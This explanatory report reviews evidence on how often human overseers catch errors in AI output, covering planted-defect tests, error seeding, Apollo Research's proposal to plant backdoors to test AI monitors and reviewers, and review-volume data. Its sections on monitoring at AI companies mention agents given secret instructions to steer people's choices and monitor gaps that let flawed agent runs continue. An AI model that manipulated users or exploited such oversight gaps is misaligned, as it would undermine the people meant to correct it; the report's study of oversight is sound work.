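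The catch rate was 39%, and only six of the 43 failures occurred because participants didn't check. In 23, participants checked in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to look over its own code. In five they investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, in five they produced the revealing evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Help with choosing a test might have prevented more of these failures than a reminder to check, which would not have helped in most cases.

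Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The improvement seems to have come from better recognising and fixing of defects. Participants checked about as often in both rounds, but of those who had revealing evidence, 11 of 15 recognised the defect in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The improvement in recognising and fixing defects was statistically significant, while the changes at earlier stages could have been chance.

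The overall catch rate also depends on whether defects count as caught when they are recognised or only when they are fixed. Participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%), including the two they found by reading the code, but only 39% were fixed. In the aquarium task, participants recognised half of the defects, but none were fixed.

Stage scoring is uncertain partly because the researchers had to interpret what participants were trying to do. Two of them agreed on 75% of the messages and tests that both coded. Someone who thinks through a risk while reading silently also leaves little trace in a log. The method works only with a known defect, because researchers must be able to say which evidence would have revealed it.

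The fix rate varied widely between defects. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. With different tasks, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to success. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that difference is the time needed to fix a defect. Ratings of thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

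A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task whose tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test. If it holds, people overseeing a system that rarely fails visibly would be less careful most of the time.

### Who did the checking, and on which models

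| Study | People checking | AI system | Share of AI work that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Online raters | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 35% and 37% |
| Xu and colleagues | Online raters | GPT-5-mini | 62% of the items with help |
| Jain and colleagues | Online raters | AI fact-checker with web search | 40% of the difficult sentences |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Online participants | GPT-3.5 | 25% |
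| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Technology employees | Magentic-UI with GPT-4o | Two-thirds |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | People with Python skills | Coding agent with planted defects | Two-thirds, half of it visibly |

As in the experiments with professionals, errors were common by design. Shi and colleagues rejected datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, including one on hidden backdoors in code where it scored 95.8%. Their results therefore apply to tasks that are hard for models.

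Most of the checkers were not experts, so these studies probably understate what a specialist could catch. An online rater with no legal training, for example, has little basis for questioning a confident answer on contract law. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Experts can still miss defects, as the physicians who reviewed drafted patient messages did.

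Findings differ on whether slower checking is better. Participants who took longer on the coding tasks dealt with more silent defects, but Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time often did not improve accuracy. Participants in their study may have spent much of the extra time working through the assistant's sub-questions, whereas a programmer who spends five more minutes on a task may be testing the code.

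Stronger models have since overtaken all those in the table. Recchia and colleagues argue that people's advantage shrinks as models learn what people know, and results from GPT-3.5 are too old to show how much it has shrunk. But in newer evidence from the largest study, unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

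## Planted defects and other tests of overseers at work

People in an experiment know they are being tested, and most experimenters show them far more errors than they would see at work. An organisation can avoid both problems by planting a few defects in an overseer's ordinary work and counting how many the overseer catches. Many countries require airports to test X-ray screeners this way, and researchers have tried it with hospital radiologists. AI safety researchers now propose it for people who review AI agents.

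### Fifty cancers in the ordinary workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 test mammograms to the screening workload of a large Boston hospital over nine months. Birdwell, the radiologist on the team, chose the cases. Fifty had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and the other 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. She included different kinds of tumour and levels of difficulty. The original reader had passed some of the cancers as normal, although the tumour was visible in hindsight.

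The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, birth date and identity number, with a matching history, and put it in the queue of images awaiting a reader. Each case went to only one of the 14 radiologists. All had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. No patient was waiting for the result, and the researchers kept the readings out of the official records. Radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test, but those who passed a planted cancer as normal did not find out. A routine testing programme would presumably show people what they had missed.

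The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, a catch rate of 70%, and wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 55% to 82%. The scores for individual radiologists are much weaker evidence, because each read only about eight planted cases, of which about four on average would have had cancer. A radiologist with a true catch rate of 70% would find all four about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time. Measuring one person's catch rate to within 10 points would take about 80 planted defects, or 15 years at this pace.

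A clinic could run the same test on AI-drafted replies to patients. It could invent a patient, write a question from them, attach a draft reply with a known error, and set the portal to block whatever the clinician sends. In a small practice, though, the clinician might notice an unfamiliar name. Altering the draft for a real patient would be more convincing but riskier, because if the block failed, the patient might act on the planted error.

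### Airport screens and laboratory samples

Airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. If the screener reports the threat, a message immediately explains that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must attend remedial training. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how well screeners do. However, one published comparison found that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, relative to airports that had not.

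*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests that ABC News reported in 2015, in which federal testers got mock weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, and testers hid some items on their bodies, so the figure isn't a miss rate for reading X-ray images. The testers were also trying to beat the system, so their success rate may be a poor guide to how often screeners miss the things that ordinary travellers forget to unpack.

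Clinical laboratories in the United States must process test samples alongside real patient samples or face sanctions. The tester knows the correct results but withholds them from the laboratory. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite this rule and the airport system as precedents for testing people who review AI. Hiding the answers, as the laboratory rule does, is easier than hiding that a test is taking place. But if staff recognise a test sample and give it extra care, its result overstates how accurately they handle the rest. The score also depends on the laboratory's machines and procedures.

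### Why people miss rare defects

Nine months after the clinical test ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. In this session, half the cases had cancer, and the readers missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers, and seven were found by all six.

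People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, review later experiments that found the same effect in trained radiologists and security officers.

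In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches to study still rarer targets. The searches came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time.

| Study | Searchers | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
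|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | Volunteers | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (1% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | 12% (50% of cases) | 30% (about 1% of cases) |
| Mitroff and Biggs | Game players | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (less than 0.15%) |

The ultra-rare items in the game may also have been harder to recognise, whereas the radiologists read the same mammograms both times. But players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared. An overseer who corrects clumsy wording all day could therefore miss a rare wrong dose, even though defects in general are common.

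People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray screening, reports that both catches and false alarms fall when targets are rare, as they would under a stricter criterion. The radiologists' results suggest that sensitivity fell too, with d′ dropping from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic while the criterion rose from −0.28 to 0.16. By these figures, the stricter criterion accounts for about 11 to 13 of the 18 percentage points by which the catch rate fell, depending on which change is applied first, and lower sensitivity accounts for the rest. This split is rough because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

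The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and read all the cases in one sitting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. That is reasonable, though radiologists who know that researchers are counting their misses may also try harder.

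All these studies used images. None measured how rarity affects whether an overseer notices a contradiction or a gap in an AI draft. The effect is probably in the same direction, but its size could be quite different.

### How planting changes the work

If people miss defects because they rarely see any, planting more should help, and Becker and colleagues found that it does. In their first experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one in ten ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers then mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 extra ones that each contained a T, which the software circled after the student responded. As a result, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the catch rate in ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

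The benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. When they planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. In the later experiment, where one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more common letter, which may explain the limit.

A clinic that planted only wrong doses might therefore make its staff better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing that an allergy was left out. Its measured catch rate would rise because the test contains only wrong doses, and the clinic could easily mistake this for a general improvement in checking. Letters on a screen are very different from clinical messages, but a planting programme should at least cover every kind of defect that matters and report a separate catch rate for each.

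Planting can also make people report more defects without making them better at telling defective items from sound ones. Chen and Howe tested a proposal to replace the second reader of each mammogram with extra images that always contained a target. In their two laboratory experiments, the extra images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, and participants were told about them. In the second experiment, which used blurred discs to imitate tumours, participants caught more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity was about the same as under double reading, and Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

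The students searching for letters raised hardly any false alarms, with or without planting. They could check a suspected target by looking closely at its shape, while a blurred disc may stay ambiguous however long one looks. By analogy, planting might work better for overseers who can check the source document than for those who must rely on judgement. Either way, planting takes time. In the first of Chen and Howe's experiments, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds with planting to decide that an image contained no target, up from 13.5 seconds under double reading.

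Planting even a few defects can change the mix of cases an overseer sees. The hospital's test cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so planted cancers outnumbered real ones by roughly two to one. Evans and colleagues thought this change was too small to affect performance. The problem would be worse with a very reliable AI system, because it would produce few real defects. A programme that planted enough defects to measure overseers' performance would then supply most of the defects they saw.

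Overseers who suspect a test can score higher than they would in normal work. Suppose an overseer catches half of all defects in normal work but recognises one planted item in five as a test, and catches all of those. The measured catch rate will be 60%. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect one. An odd patient name, an implausible error or a predictable schedule, such as the first Monday of every month, could give a test away.

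Feedback teaches people what they missed, but also what planted defects look like. In Becker's fourth experiment, planting targets improved detection even without feedback. The group that received feedback found 75.1% of targets and the other group found 68.0%. The researchers attribute this gap partly to motivation, but it did not differ reliably between blocks with and without planted targets, so the two groups may simply have differed in ability.

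### Planted defects and real ones

A planted-defect test can also help estimate how many real defects an overseer misses, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted defects and, over the same period, 35 real ones. If the 70% catch rate holds for real defects, there were 35 / 0.70 = 50 of them, and the overseer missed 15.

The estimate depends on planted and real defects being equally hard to find. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes a way to check this. The ratio ρ compares how often a checker misses the AI system's own defects with how often the same checker misses defects from another source:

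ρ = escape rate / (prevalence × miss rate on planted defects)

A ratio (ρ) of 1 means that the overseer misses real and planted defects equally often. Suppose 10% of outputs are defective and the overseer misses 30% of planted defects. At a ratio of 1, the expected escape rate is 3% of all outputs. If a spot check of finished work finds a rate of 6%, ρ is 2, and the overseer is missing 60% of the real defects. In the error-seeding example, catching 35 real defects would then imply a total of about 88, with about 53 escapes instead of 15.

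Ghanem designed the ratio mainly to detect AI checkers that share the blind spots of the AI they check. A human reviewer can develop the same weakness by reading the AI's verdict before forming a view. Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to record their own judgement first, although the paper reports no new experiment. The ratio is useful to an organisation with human overseers because it combines results from planted defects and spot checks, each of which provides a number the other doesn't. The organisation also needs to know the prevalence of defects, which it can estimate by closely inspecting a random sample of outputs before anyone reviews them.

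The AI system's own past errors are the obvious source of realistic defects, but an organisation knows only about the errors that somebody found, and those may be the easier ones. Birdwell reduced this problem by including cancers that an earlier reader had missed and a later examination revealed. Including more such cases would have lowered the catch rate, so a planted-defect score always depends on who chose the defects and how. Test sets also become less useful as people learn them, and Ghanem recommends keeping them secret and rotating them.

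Ghanem would also track other signs of poor checking, including how often reviewers override the AI compared with its known error rate. The paper states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That claim is too strong when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no defects.

### Apollo Research's measure for AI companies

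Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo published a report on the leading AI companies' growing use of AI agents to do AI research and review other agents' work. AI monitors examine most of what the agents do, and people see only a tiny fraction of it. Apollo proposes that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

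The proposal's wording leaves unclear whether a flaw counts as caught if a monitor flags it but a reviewer dismisses it. Suppose a company plants 100 backdoors. The monitors flag 80, and reviewers confirm 56 of those and dismiss the other 24. Reviewers find another 5 on their own. Neither the monitors nor the reviewers identified the remaining 15, so with the 24 that were dismissed, 39 backdoors remain in the code. The company could report a 15% escape rate under a literal reading of the proposal, although 39% of the planted backdoors escaped. A standard based on this measure should count a flaw as caught only if a person confirms it, and should require companies to report how many flaws were missed or dismissed at each stage.

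Apollo has planted failures in real records of agent activity to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or publicly shared a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Outsiders therefore do not know how often these reviewers, whom the report calls the last line of defence, catch failures.

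The report also proposes planting flawed recommendations in the decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. It cites a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. Planting flaws suits these decisions less well than code review, because a company makes few such decisions and many people discuss each one. Planting a dozen flawed recommendations without arousing suspicion would take years.

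Speed matters as well, because an agent can continue to do damage after someone notices a problem. Apollo proposes adding up the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. This would count as a success in a catch rate, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

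### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, where they have to explain the work much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

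Team members may use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must understand the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for their decisions in depth. A good general grasp of the results is enough, and they don't have to explain neural network behaviour that the field itself can't explain. The team can divide up the questions, as long as someone can answer for each important part. Members must also disclose anything they learned only after approving the work.

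A team would fail if it showed a serious gap in understanding. The company would then have to hold back anything that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem. If a team failed repeatedly, it would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw releases that relied on the team's work. Individuals would face no disciplinary action, because fear of punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

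An audit of this kind would complement a planted-defect test. The audit doesn't produce a catch rate, and an engineer could explain a training program very well despite having missed a malicious line in it. A planted-defect test might reveal that kind of oversight. But planted defects cover only the kinds of error the tester thought of, while an auditor can follow an unexpected answer into a part of the work that nobody understands.

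Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they know they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. No AI company has yet tried the audits, and the grading rules are untested. There is no ground truth for an auditor's verdict, so if two auditors gave different grades, nobody could be certain which was right. Bodkin and colleagues propose comparing auditors to make their grading more consistent, and they recommend starting with a pilot in which a failed audit would not stop any work.

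### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and doesn't require anyone to measure that share. A company could point to a training course, a clear display and a stop button without knowing how many errors its overseers catch.

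The older rules for airports and laboratories are stricter on this point. Threat Image Projection measures each airport screener's catch rate, and screeners with a low rate must retrain. The laboratory rule requires tests on samples with known answers, although the results measure the accuracy of the laboratory as a whole. Among the proposals for AI companies, Apollo's would require a measured miss rate, while the proposal for comprehension audits would not.

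Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to turn their measures into a reporting standard. Companies would send the results to the government or publish them in their safety reports, and independent assessors would check them. The proposal doesn't say what miss rate would be acceptable. The acceptable rate would have to depend on the harm a missed flaw could do, since a rate that is tolerable for untidy code could be disastrous for backdoors.

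## What work records and workers' own reports reveal

A planted-defect test takes time to set up, and Evans and colleagues needed nine months to put 100 mammograms through one hospital. Most organisations already have evidence that takes less time to gather. The software in which people review AI outputs usually records what they approved, what they changed and when, and managers can ask staff how the checking is going.

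### What logs record

| Measure | What the log records | What remains unknown without ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The share of outputs that the overseer rejects | Whether the rejected outputs were defective, and how many defective ones the overseer accepted |
| Review time | The time between opening an output and deciding on it | Whether the overseer was reading, and what they noticed |
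| Edits | The words that the overseer changed | Whether the changes fixed errors, suited the overseer's taste or added new errors |
| Reversals | Approved work that somebody later undid | Defects that nobody noticed or that somebody fixed in another way |
| Time from flag to fix | How long people took to deal with a flagged problem | Problems that nobody flagged |

Logs are more reliable for detecting careless review than for confirming that a review was careful. Someone who approves a 900-word note four seconds after opening it can't have read it, but someone who takes four minutes may have read it closely or spent the time on a phone call.

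The average time from flag to fix can fall when checking gets worse. If a monitor stops flagging subtle problems, the average covers only the few glaring ones, which people can deal with quickly.

### Two clinics with the same override rate

Suppose two clinics each receive 10,000 AI-drafted replies a month, and clinicians in both reject 200 (2%). In the first clinic, 200 drafts are defective, and the clinicians reject 180 of those along with 20 sound ones. In the second, 2,000 are defective, and the clinicians reject 200 of those and send the other 1,800.

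To tell them apart, each clinic could have experts closely inspect 300 random drafts before the clinicians see them. On average, the experts would find 6 defective drafts in the first clinic (2%) and 60 in the second (20%). Overseers can't reject more defective outputs than they reject in total, so

catch rate ≤ override rate / prevalence

In the second clinic, this limits the catch rate to 10%, or to between 8% and 13% after allowing for sampling error. The clinic has established, without planting any defects, that its clinicians are missing about nine in ten defective drafts.

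In the first clinic the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. A clinician who rejected 2% of drafts at random would produce the same two numbers. The experts therefore also need to read the rejected drafts, which gives the catch rate itself:

catch rate = override rate × share of rejections that were right / prevalence

If the experts agree with 180 of the 200 rejections, the catch rate is 2% × 90% / 2%, or 90%. If the clinicians rejected drafts at random, the experts would agree with only about 4, and the catch rate would be 2%. The exercise takes 500 expert readings per clinic. If clinicians usually repair bad drafts instead of rejecting them, the clinic would also have to count those repairs.

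### Twice the code, and no more reverts

Software companies keep some of the most complete work records. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on and approve before somebody merges it into the main code. The software that manages pull requests logs every step, including whether a merged change was later reverted because it caused trouble.

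*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

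| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra load went into approvals without comment. By the end, roughly nine times as many changes went through without human review as before, because volume had grown and the share reviewed had fallen.

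Reverts nevertheless made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The company's records contain some evidence that reviewers continued to take care. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Reviewers had too much code of every kind to review, but they don't seem to have approved AI code with less scrutiny because a machine wrote it.

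### Do reverts reveal hidden defects?

For a defect to lead to a revert, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. So, leaving aside reverts for other reasons,

revert rate = escape rate × share of escaped defects noticed × share of those undone

A hypothetical company merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 30 are defective. People notice 12 of the defective changes and revert 3 of those, so the revert rate is 0.3% and 18 defects stay hidden. A year later, the company merges 2,000 changes a month, of which 120 are defective. With more code and less time to look at it, people notice only 24 of the defective changes and revert 6. The revert rate is still 0.3%, but 96 defects are now hidden, more than five times as many.

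Nothing in the records of He and colleagues suggests that this happened at their company, but a flat revert rate doesn't rule it out. When output is climbing steeply, the rate also looks better than it is, because today's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when output was smaller. Defects that take a year to surface wouldn't appear at all for the changes merged in 2026.

A revert rate is best at detecting errors that visibly break something soon after release, because people notice these whether or not anyone reviewed the change. A subtle security flaw can go unnoticed in merged code indefinitely, and estimating the number of such flaws would require a spot check of merged changes. An easier step is to look back at each serious defect that surfaces and record who reviewed the change and how long the defect went undiscovered. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind and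 note that its results come late because the defects have to surface first.

### Less comment on each line

Bodkin and colleagues also examined public code, which helps because one company could be unusual. Their data cover 2,135 repositories that 224 organisations working on AI keep on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

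The review rate for pull requests with no trace of AI stayed close to 80%. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors, so a few busy projects may account for the difference.

The number of comments fell much further. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines of code in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote about 1.4 per thousand lines in pull requests with traces of AI and 1.8 in those without. The second group certainly includes some AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace, so we can learn little about how people treat AI code by comparing the two groups.

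Bodkin and colleagues read the fall as a sign of reduced attention, but it could also come from the growth in code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.8 times as many lines, the rate would drop from 4.0 to 1.4, which is about what happened. That fits the company studied by He and colleagues, where the median reviewer commented as often as before while the amount of code grew. Reviewers may be working as hard as before but giving each line about a third of the attention.

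Whether more defects escape as a result depends on what the extra lines contain. AI tools can produce long tests and documentation that need little comment, and the count included automatically generated files. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. AI reviewers, which the analysis excluded, may now make some of the comments that people used to make.

Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. Among repositories active throughout the study period, the figure was about 40%. These accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may run simple scripts that update version numbers, and those updates hardly need a reviewer.

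### How much agent activity people see

People check a far smaller share of AI work for safety inside the companies that build the most capable models. Pistillo and colleagues estimated this share from the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its internal coding agents' work went to a person for review.

Anthropic's disclosures allow a similar calculation. Its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. After AI models filter and summarise the flags, people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and roughly one in every one to two million overall.

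These numbers describe dedicated safety review and leave out the ordinary attention engineers give their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and Pistillo and colleagues put the November figure at 5.7. But an intervention is weak evidence of checking. Bodkin and colleagues note that the intervention rate doesn't distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who saw the program fail and told the agent to try again.

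A random sample can be informative even if it is a tiny share of the stream. Fifty random transcripts a week would add up to 2,600 a year. If a perfect reader found nothing wrong in any of them, the rule of three would put the rate of bad transcripts below about 0.12%. But in a stream of 50 million transcripts a week, 0.12% is 60,000 a week, which would be far too loose a limit for a company worried about one agent planting one backdoor.

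Anthropic's 50 transcripts are a targeted sample of flagged cases, not a random one, so they leave out any misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Adding even a modest random sample of unflagged transcripts would give the company some evidence about that missed misbehaviour.

Small review teams have little spare capacity. Anthropic has reported that reviewers almost always examine transcripts within a week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster.

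### What clinicians change

Records of edits contain more detail than records of approvals or reverts, because they preserve the text before and after the change. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with finished notes from 200 patient visits at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Eight coders sorted 713 edited passages by what the clinician had changed, and a passage could fall into several categories.

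| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures or orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terminology | 11.6% |
| Tone or certainty | 7.2% |

Many of these edits appear to correct errors in the drafts. In one example from the coding scheme, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. In other edits, clinicians corrected a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or changed "due to" to "likely due to". A later reader of the note would have had little chance of spotting these errors.

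The table probably overstates slightly how much clinicians focused on content. The coding scheme had no category for reorganising or shortening a draft, although Guo and colleagues often observed both. Coders also agreed only moderately on which category applied.

We can't calculate a catch rate from these notes either, because the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not check whether the draft or the finished version was correct. If a clinician misremembered a dose and changed a draft that had been right, the table would count the change as a medication edit. The study is more useful as a guide to where drafts go wrong. A hospital planning planted defects or targeted checks could start with orders, doses and overconfident diagnoses, though the errors clinicians overlook may be of other kinds.

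Another approach is to estimate how much editing AI drafts need and compare that with how much clinicians actually edit them. A Dartmouth team has made the estimate but not the comparison. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), the team analysed more than 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and estimated how much editing AI drafts would need to match what clinicians would write. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux complained of persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, whereas her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

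The team did not measure the time physicians actually spend on editing. It also developed a training method that reduced the estimated editing by 26%. If a clinic adopted a model trained this way and its logs then showed 26% fewer edits, better drafts could explain the drop, but a 60% drop would probably mean that the clinicians had also become less careful. Logged edits can thus be compared with an estimate of the editing needed, just as an override rate can be compared with an independent error rate. The editing estimate is a rougher standard, because a physician's own reply isn't always right and two good replies can differ in most of their words.

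### What people believe about their own work

The best-known test of workers' own impressions of their speed with AI is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomised whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

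METR's earlier finding that AI slowed developers down is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported new estimates in which developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers now refused to do some tasks without AI and left them out of the study. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was probably helping Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

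The developers misjudged how long their own work had taken, even though they had just finished it and had a clock available. Overseers have a harder time judging what share of defects they catch, because they can't remember defects they never noticed. If they estimate that share from the defects they recall finding, they will tend to overrate themselves.

People's reports are more useful for learning how checking gets done. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes developers who struggled to keep up with the volume of pull requests and warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped review. A log would record a skipped review as an ordinary approval. Developers have little reason to invent such an admission, so it deserves some weight even without a measurement to support it. They also said that AI reviewers made their reviews faster and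 better, but in the survey, developers who used them were no less likely to have trouble keeping up.

### One in four executives

Surveys of managers attract more attention but support weaker conclusions. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. In the same survey, 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output that nobody had reviewed. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45% were very confident and 39% somewhat confident, and that the question was about an annual report.

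Workiva sells software for traceable, auditable financial reporting and recommends platforms of that type as the remedy in its press release. It polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives, but the release doesn't give the wording of the questions or say which group the 26% refers to. The wording matters because Lagonsin (2026) describes the same 26% in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* as errors that audits had caught before they reached anyone outside. Workiva's account is the better authority on its own survey, but the release doesn't include enough detail to confirm which description is right.

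Workiva presents the two figures as a disconnect between belief and evidence. If both refer to the same people, the share who gave both answers could be as low as 10%, since 84% and 26% add up to 110%. Someone who saw one error reach the board in a year of otherwise accurate reports could also reasonably remain somewhat confident.

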